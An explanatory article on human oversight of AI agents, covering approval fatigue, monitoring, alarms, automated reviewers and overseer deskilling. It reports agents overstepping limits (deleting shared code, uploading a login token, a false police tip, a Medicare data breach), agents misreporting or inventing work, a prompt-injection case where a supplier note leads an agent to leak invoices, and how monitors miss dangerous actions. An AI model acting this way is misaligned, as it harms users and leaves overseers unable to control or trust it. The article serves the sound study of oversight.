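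Many people who tire of approving actions eventually turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files, and linked 105 of them to the user's part in approving actions. In 80 of the 290, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little control over. The person who set up the system may still believe that a human approves every action after users have stopped doing so.

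### Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice one dangerous request among routine ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

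The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the remaining counts can be found by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

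Requiring both the testers and the automated reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. The commands the reviewer missed may also have been harder for people to catch, although these numbers are small.

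The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83 percent even when fresh. They may have trusted the agent, been used to clicking "yes" in their own work, or seen too little in the prompt to judge it. The experiment can't separate these causes.

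Anthropic compares this with how its customers behave. They approve 97 percent of single permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions people catch. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect approver would approve 97 percent, and people often reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because it is dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that people consider plans but often approve single commands without thinking. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

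The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, who may well do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier. Anthropic makes the product and published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default, and it benefits if customers let its agents run for hours without interruption. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100 percent of the dangerous commands, but the published account gives no figure for how often the testers or the reviewer refused harmless requests in the experiment.

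Anthropic's comparison of real sessions only partly answers the first of these objections. Among the May and June sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. The users were doing their own work, but they chose which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm.

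Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It said in an earlier post that automated review is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" there. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which tested people clicking through routine prompts, not an engineer studying one important change. But the experiment doesn't show that the engineer would do well. A company that follows the advice should make sure these reviews don't come after a long series of routine prompts.

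### Doctors and a failing AI

Fatigue is an even less likely explanation for the results of a trial that Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published in November in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). The 48 participants each made only 40 decisions, at their own pace, and could take a break halfway. Eighteen were final-year medical students, and most of the others were doctors early in their training. They listened to heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The instructions said the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

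The researchers then made the advice less accurate with each block of ten recordings, so that it was right 90, 60, 50 and then 0 percent of the time. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

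In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The researchers knew this because half of the participants had to answer before they saw the advice. Those first answers did not get significantly worse from block to block, so the recordings had not become harder. Bad advice had led people away from answers they could have reached by themselves.

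Only six participants (12.5 percent) reported the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 percent said it had become less reliable. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so some may have concluded that they were the ones getting worse. The 96 percent figure probably made this more likely, because it gave them reason to doubt themselves rather than the software.

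Few real medical systems go from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases, and a subtler decline might be even harder to notice. Outside the trial, doctors also normally have a patient in front of them and other test results to compare. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, medical training and unlimited replays were not enough for most of these participants to notice that the AI had become useless.

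### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a common remedy for anchoring, but it did not improve overall accuracy in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52 percent, while those who saw the advice first scored 65 percent. Each group had only 24 people, so this difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

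Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that student teachers at a Chinese university were misled less often by AI advice when they made their own judgment before seeing it. The students read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI's advice was wrong in half of the scenarios. In those, students who judged first ended up with the right plan and reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the advice first. The students who judged first also copied the wrong advice completely about half as often. When the advice was right, the two groups did about equally well.

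In Agudo and colleagues' experiment with 150 people, 66 percent of those who judged the defendant before seeing the wrong advice were correct, compared with 37 percent of those who judged after seeing it. But the first group lost most of this advantage when they saw the advice and gave a final verdict. A second experiment with 260 people and clearer cases had the same result.

| Study | Answers right when the AI was wrong: saw advice first | Judged first |
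|---|---|---|
| Dong Yan, student teachers | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 34.2% | 43.2% (may be chance) |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment, right in all three such cases | 29.5% | 31.3% (may be chance) |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 64.6% | 52.1% |

The figures for Agudo and colleagues show how many people were right when they confirmed or modified the AI's verdict. This was the last step only for those who judged first. The rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks and scoring differ, but the pattern has some plausible explanations. The student teachers had to choose a reason as well as an answer, and could check the AI's reason against the scenario. The heart-sound participants could only replay the recording and look at two pictures of the sound. They rated their own listening skills as average, and the system's reported accuracy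 was 96 percent. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged first then had to confirm or modify the AI's verdict, so they started again from the AI's answer rather than their own.

This suggests keeping the first judgement instead of letting the approver revise it. Software can compare the person's answer with the AI's and send any disagreement to a second person, which is close to what Agudo and colleagues propose. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person working alone is right in 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 26 cases, which the second person examines, and both be wrong in two, which go unnoticed. But the first person still does the whole job in all 100 cases, so the organisation saves no labour. The method makes sense for decisions such as diagnoses, where avoiding mistakes matters much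 more than avoiding the extra work.

Warnings are an easier remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which researchers told people how often an AI was wrong, or just that it could be. In the first two, people who received the message made fewer errors. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they were using the AI, though it helped afterwards, when they worked alone. These results are a reason to tell approvers the error rate, but not to expect much from that alone. The rate also has to be current. In the heart-sound trial, the 96 percent figure no longer described the system by the second block.

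### The case for approval

Even with results like these, human approval can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, while a supervisor may notice it only afterwards. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused an agent's harmful change to a real open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

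The approver also has information that the software lacks. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through, it found that the reviewer had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, may not expect the agent to overwrite the project's history. She knows what she meant, so she can settle the question at once if the approval prompt makes clear what the agent is about to do.

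People do much better under other conditions. Ting Yan had 34 people without a software background approve or block each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant during an imaginary day of emails and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of these on average and let through 94 percent of the actions the task required. Much of what they missed was fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

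That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough, and the two tasks differed. Ting Yan's participants had 18 decisions to make instead of dozens, the prompts described each action in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. In real use bad requests are much rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. An organisation can't make bad requests more common, but it can control how many requests people get and what information the prompts include.

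### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest way to reduce the number of prompts is to let software handle actions that need no human judgement, such as reading ordinary files or editing a copy that the user can restore. Each remaining request can then cover more actions. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. A person can then see that twenty changes make no sense together, even if each looks reasonable by itself.

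The high rejection rate for plans supports this, but a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed the agent would follow its plan. An agent may depart from its plan halfway through, so approving the plan should not count as approving its irreversible steps. The software still has to hold those steps until a person approves them.

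Asking users to set rules in advance worked less well. Another 35 people in the study by Ting Yan chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Their rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but their rate of blocking unwanted activity was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked about every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and when prompted they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. The people who were asked about every action approved only 40 percent of the same actions.

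Selection could explain part of that gap, because people strict enough to choose "never" did not see the prompt. But the group also blocked less in total, so fewer prompts evidently don't make people more careful with the ones that remain. Rules help when they decide something in advance, as "never delete my photographs" does, but a list of "ask me" settings mostly adds a step at the beginning.

### Independent information

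A person can refuse a bad request only if the approval prompt contains the reason to refuse it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, but nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices, which the user wanted to keep private.

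The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt to find out what an approver needs to see. Each person answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
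| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information also seemed to help, because one sentence above the buttons linked the file to the raw invoices. However, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, the organised version did no better than the log. Approvers given more information also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

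The information in the last two versions came from software that recorded what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. A fluent explanation from the agent can persuade an approver who has nothing to compare it with. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 percent of practitioners said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At the bank, the equivalent is using the customer's phone number from the bank's own records, because a number in the payment request could belong to the swindler.

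### Time to think

Better prompts take longer to answer. At the median times in the table, 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the organised evidence. A developer who spends nearly two hours a day on approvals will soon try to turn them off.

This is why the number of decisions and the time for each have to change together. Suppose the company replaces the 200 requests with six, one for the plan and five for irreversible steps. If the developer still spends 54 minutes on approvals, each decision gets nine minutes, which is enough to open the file, read the log and ask a colleague. If the company also counts this time as part of the job, the developer has less reason to hurry.

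Extra time doesn't help reviewers much if they have nothing useful to do with it. The participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, and most still failed to notice the AI's decline. They needed a way to check the AI's record, such as the results of its last ten cases. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks. People caught fewer problems after 50 prompts, which is a good reason to try a limit well below that number. But Anthropic did not report testing whether a break restores attention, so a company would have to measure this for its own staff.

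### Authority to refuse without penalty

An approver who has the evidence and the time may still say yes because saying no is more trouble. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and officials can change its rating. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of those it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A second person must validate any change to a rating, which is a reasonable safeguard but makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Officials may also agree for other reasons, such as not knowing how often the system is wrong.

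An organisation can reduce this difference without letting people override the system carelessly. It could have the second person examine a random sample of agreements as well as the overrides, or ask for a one-line reason whether the approver agrees or overrides. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding scrutiny, dropping targets for output volume, and choosing approvers who don't benefit from the output they approve. Most developers who use coding agents don't meet the last condition, because each refusal delays their own work. Important changes should be approved by someone whose work a refusal wouldn't delay.

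The software can also penalise refusal. If the agent stops completely whenever someone refuses an action, the approver loses the rest of the afternoon's work. Refusing is much less disruptive if the agent sets the refused step aside and continues with unrelated tasks. None of these experiments varied the consequences of refusal for the approver, so the evidence for reducing them is weaker than the evidence for giving approvers better information. A company could start by finding out what happened to the last few people who refused an action, including whether any had to explain the delay to a manager.

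## Having a person supervise a running system

A system that doesn't wait for approval keeps working when nobody is watching it, so on-the-loop oversight depends heavily on what the organisation sets up before the system starts.

### The supervision procedure

Suppose the imaginary bank lets its software release payments at once, with an analyst on the loop. The bank has six things to arrange.

1. Set the limits within which the system may act. The software might release payments of up to £5,000 and hold larger ones for approval. A separate program should enforce these limits, along with any automatic stops and rate limits, so that a fault in the software can't remove them.
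2. Choose signals that would change if something went wrong. They should not all come from the software itself. If the fraud scoring breaks, the scores may still look normal, while customer complaints and payments to new payees go up.
3. Set an alarm on each signal, and write down what the analyst should do when it sounds.
4. Assign a named overseer to every hour the system runs, with a colleague who can take over. The overseer needs authority to stop the system without asking anyone. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails reached plenty of staff, but reading them was not clearly anyone's job.
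5. Provide a stop control and a safe state, including a plan for half-finished payments. The control has to work even if the software has frozen.
6. Keep records of what the system did, which alarms sounded, who answered them and how long that took. The software should not be able to alter them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an AI agent's summary of its work with the raw log, because the two can differ.

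Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, divide supervision by when it happens. People can set the permitted actions in advance, watch in real time, or review logs afterwards. Reviewing logs takes far fewer staff because nobody has to be present while the system runs, but only someone watching in real time can stop a fault in progress. People are also worse at watching in real time than at the other two.

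### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens over the Bay of Biscay for the blips of German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, they were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

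Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, and the person watching had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

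Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. The same pattern appeared in later experiments with many other tasks, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried some remedies. The half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, people had to listen for a telephone while they watched. This made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when someone called after an hour to urge them to try harder. In a third version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where the watchers had been told to expect more signals, but this made no difference. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, although the telephone call provided both.

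Bainbridge somewhat overstated the results of this research in concluding that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" beyond about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, includes results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to slightly above 50. A person who catches half the faults is still somewhat useful, but few organisations would want to rely on that person alone.

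People supervising real systems may well miss a larger share of problems than the participants in those three experiments did. The signals in the experiments came about 30 times an hour, while a serious fault in the bank's software might occur twice a year, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer.

### The dispute over what declines

Psychologists agree that detections fall over time but have argued since the 1960s about why. There are three main explanations. The analyst at the bank could lose sensitivity and become worse at telling a strange payment from a normal one. She could become stricter and want more evidence before she reports anything. Or she could have lapses, when her attention wanders and she takes in nothing.

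False alarms help to distinguish the first two. If she has become stricter about what she reports, she will report fewer bad payments and fewer good ones. If she has lost sensitivity, she will report fewer bad payments, but her false alarms will stay level or rise.

By the late 1970s, most of the evidence suggested that people detect less over time because they become stricter about what they report. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, however, found lost sensitivity in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this loss could be an illusion. In many modern experiments, the task is so easy that people make almost no false alarms even at the start. When they become stricter, their detections fall but their false alarms can barely decrease, so the standard formulas show lower sensitivity even if it hasn't changed.

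To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for animals with four legs. For some participants, the stream also included animals without four legs, which tempted them into false alarms. The researchers compared only responses to the two kinds of animal and found that people had become stricter but their sensitivity had not changed. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored a lot of older work.

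A 2021 experiment by McCarley and Yamani found signs of all three causes. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that later studies using the same method have confirmed only two of them, strictness and lapses. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but says that ruling out real losses in every kind of task is unwarranted.

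The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display helps with lost sensitivity, and breaks or loud sounds help with lapses. Strictness about what to report is harder to call a failure. One theory is that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and reasonably adjust as they learn how rare signals are. The bank can counter this strictness by making it quick and unembarrassing to report something when unsure.

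It is also unclear how far this applies to a busy screen. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance hardly declined, but they missed many signals throughout. Supervising a dozen AI agents is probably more like these experiments than like Mackworth's, so steady performance during a shift doesn't mean that the overseer is catching most faults.

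### Alarms, and noticing when an alarm fails

If people can't watch reliably for rare faults, software has to do it and sound an alarm. Bainbridge pointed out that this leaves the same problem, because someone then has to notice when the alarm itself has stopped working. Operators won't pay much attention to equipment that has run well for months. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

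She suggested "alarms on alarms" if necessary. At the bank, the alarm program could send a short message every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if two minutes pass without one. The device can fail too, but it is simple enough that the analyst can test it at the start of each shift by unplugging the connection. The messages show only that the alarm program is running, so to test whether it still detects faults, the bank has to feed it a fake one from time to time and see whether the analyst's phone rings.

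Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A machine that gets gradually worse is harder to supervise than one that stops completely. A list of completed jobs doesn't show whether an AI agent succeeded on its first attempt or its fiftieth, so it is worth having a separate alarm for the number of attempts.

Setting an alarm at a lower level catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Suppose 40 payments an hour normally go to new payees, each independently of the others. An alarm at 50 will sound by chance about once every 14 hours, and an alarm at 60 about once every three weeks. If a fault raises the average to 55, the alarm at 50 has about a three in four chance of sounding in the first hour, and the alarm at 60 about one in four. The more sensitive alarm is clearly better if it is the only one. But if the bank has a hundred alarms that sensitive, they will produce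 about seven false alarms every hour, and the analyst will soon stop believing them.

### How many alarms one person can handle

Industrial plants have dealt with this for decades. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Information that needs no response belongs on a screen the operator can check when she chooses.

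Most of the alarm targets that plants use come from the American standard ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide published by an association of engineering companies. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles the targets from both.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
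| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The first target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. One alarm every ten minutes, or 72 over twelve hours, would therefore take up all of the operator's time, so the target makes more sense as a ceiling than as a comfortable workload.

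An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. It is usually defined as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods happen because one fault sets off others. A failed pump lowers a pressure, which stops a second pump, which raises a temperature, and each of these triggers its own alarm.

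Operators faced an alarm flood at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, lightning upset the process, and for several hours an alarm went off every two or three seconds. The operators didn't notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused an explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with. If they shared them equally, each had about 125 every ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which a flood begins.

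Too many alarms on ordinary days do damage more slowly. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998 and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. The control room had 300 to 400 alarms a day, an average of only two or three every ten minutes, and operators routinely ignored them. One incident at the plant produced 8,500 alarms.

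A few badly set alarms that sound repeatedly often make up much of the alarm load, so removing them usually does the most good for the least effort. The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests giving about 80 percent of alarms a low priority and only 5 percent a high one, because an operator can't use priorities if every alarm is marked urgent.

The targets come from large plants with central control rooms, and IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. They also predate the latest edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024). For AI agents, the ten-minute figure is the one to change. If the overseer needs 20 minutes to read what an agent has been doing and put it right, they can handle at most three alarms an hour. Making an accident more than ten times less likely is also a lot to expect from an alarm and a person. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*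 classes an arrangement relied on for that much in the process industries as a safety instrumented system, to which a separate engineering standard applies.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it runs acceptably with nobody attending to it. The interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it back on track. The number of robots one person can handle is called the fan-out (FO):

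FO = NT/IT + 1

Each robot is left alone for a time NT and then attended to for a time IT, so a full cycle lasts NT + IT. Because each robot takes IT of the person's time per cycle, one person can handle (NT + IT)/IT robots, or NT/IT + 1.

If a robot can run unattended for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, one person can supervise six robots. The person spends the first 2 minutes on robot one, the next 2 on robot two, and finishes with robot six at minute 12. By then, robot one has been alone for 10 minutes and needs attention again.

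With six robots, the person has no free time, and any intervention that takes longer than expected delays all the others. With five, the work takes 83 percent of the person's time, and with four it takes 67 percent. The interaction time (IT) also has to include the time spent remembering what each robot was doing. If that adds a minute, IT becomes 3 minutes and the fan-out drops to 4.3, which in practice means four robots. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes the formula as an upper bound for vehicles of one kind that work independently.

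Neglect time is harder to measure, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the time a robot is active instead. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, point out that neglect time combines how long the robot can manage by itself with how long the person thinks it can. A nervous supervisor who checks every five minutes can handle only three of the robots in the example. A trusting one who returns every 20 minutes will seem to manage 11, but each robot will work below standard for half the time it is left alone.

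Perkins and colleagues tested the older formulas and found that they overestimate how large a team one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found the opposite, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out, but it relied on mathematics and simulation. Handling requests in a better order can also raise the maximum. The newer study, by Perkins and colleagues, is the safer guide for deciding how many people to hire.

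The formula also assumes that robots need help at different times. Suppose six AI agents use the same model, and an update makes them all go wrong together. If the overseer needs two minutes to fix each agent and harm follows after five minutes, she saves two of the six. For shared faults, the number she can save depends on the time to harm divided by the interaction time, not on the neglect time. A single control that halts all six agents would help more here than another overseer.

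Robotaxis show both situations. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, the formula would require each car to run for 42 minutes between requests. The comparison is loose, because not every car is on the road at once, and the assistants respond to requests from cars instead of watching each one drive.

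In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some of them requested confirmation from a human assistant. Waymo said that the surge in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

### Automated reviewers

If there are too many actions for people to check, an organisation can have an automated reviewer, often a second AI model, examine each action and pass it, block it or escalate it to a person. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and the reviewer passes 9,900, blocks 50 and escalates 50. At three minutes per action, a person would need two and a half hours to check the escalated actions, compared with 500 hours to check all 10,000.

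The person now sees only the actions the reviewer escalates. If 20 actions a day are dangerous and the reviewer catches 89 percent of them, as Anthropic's did in its experiment with dangerous commands, about two a day will get through without anyone looking at them.

The reviewer's work therefore needs checking too, but as with partial checks, adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If the second also catches 89 percent of dangerous actions and its misses are independent of the first's, about one dangerous action gets through every four days, compared with two a day if both miss exactly the same actions. Two models trained on similar text may well misinterpret the same command, and a hidden instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead a reviewer that reads the same document.

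Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) provides the classic evidence that separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases. The programs were reliable, each failing on about 700 cases on average. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been unrelated. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

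The student programmers hadn't copied each other, but different students went wrong on the same inputs because some inputs were harder than others. AI models are probably less independent than those students, since they share so much of their training data and methods, though the experiment can't show that.

The same data also show that the extra programs were well worth having. If three of the 27 programs were chosen at random to vote, at least two would be wrong on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one, so anyone who had multiplied the failure rates together would have been far too confident.

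One way to make a reviewer's mistakes less like the agent's is to use a much simpler checker. A program that blocks any payment above a limit doesn't understand payments, so a cleverly worded invoice can't change its decision, and a person can read the whole program. It catches only what its rule covers, but it ends the chain of reviewers checking reviewers, as a small proof-checking kernel does for long proofs.

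Another is to have the reviewer work from different evidence. If the agent reports that it has deleted 12 duplicate records, a reviewer that only reads the report can judge whether it sounds plausible, but one that counts the records in the database before and after can check whether 12 are gone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest occasionally giving the agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem or invents a summary.

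The organisation also has to plant errors and measure what share of them the whole arrangement catches, since it can't combine the catch rates of the separate parts without knowing how much the errors they catch overlap. A measured rate goes out of date when either model changes. Recent AI models have become harder to monitor, according to a December 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

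### Incidents that came to light months later

An incident from 2026 suggests that even the company that builds an AI system can take months to find and report what an agent has done. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

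In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Part of such a delay may come from slow reporting rather than slow detection, and the two need different remedies. Detection is difficult here because both agents acted on somebody else's system. A false tip doesn't slow down the company's servers or annoy its customers, so the usual signals may not change. An organisation whose agents can reach the internet needs an alarm on what they send out, for example one triggered when an agent submits a form to a site that isn't on an approved list. To avoid slow reporting, it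 needs to decide beforehand who will call the affected party and within how many hours.

### How supervision erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and people keep that knowledge by doing the work. Once an agent takes over the work, the overseer gets steadily less practice. The agent also handles the easy cases, so the overseer sees only the rare and difficult ones.

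Bainbridge had made much the same argument about process plants. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, and the output swings back and forth. After a long time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. If he takes over during a fault, he also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

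The evidence that AI erodes people's skills is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of reduced critical thinking among people who use AI a lot, developers' complaints that their work has become stultifying, and early brain-scan evidence from people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this evidence comes from people using AI for their own work, rather than from studies that tracked overseers' skills over time.

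*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for other examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

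Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself when approvals serve as training data. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. This is plausible, but they only suggest it and don't show that it happens.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that a person who has forgotten how to do the work will benefit less from a good explanation. A third objection, that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, depends on capabilities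 that they say nobody has yet demonstrated.

Their remedies fall partly on the developer and partly on the employer:

- Bounded autonomy: the agent has a fixed list of things it may do alone.
- Unaided practice: overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.
- Planted errors in the agent's output. An overseer who misses one takes a break, changes task or gets more training.
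- Audits of past decisions, and of how long reviews take. If reviews get shorter while the work gets more complex, attention is probably slipping.

Practice addresses the problem most directly, and the time it takes is easy to calculate. An analyst who handles payments by hand for one hour of an eight-hour day loses an eighth of her supervising time. Bainbridge recommended a similar arrangement, in which operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or use simulators where that is impossible. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on real faults. That investment is hard to justify to a finance department when the system almost never fails.

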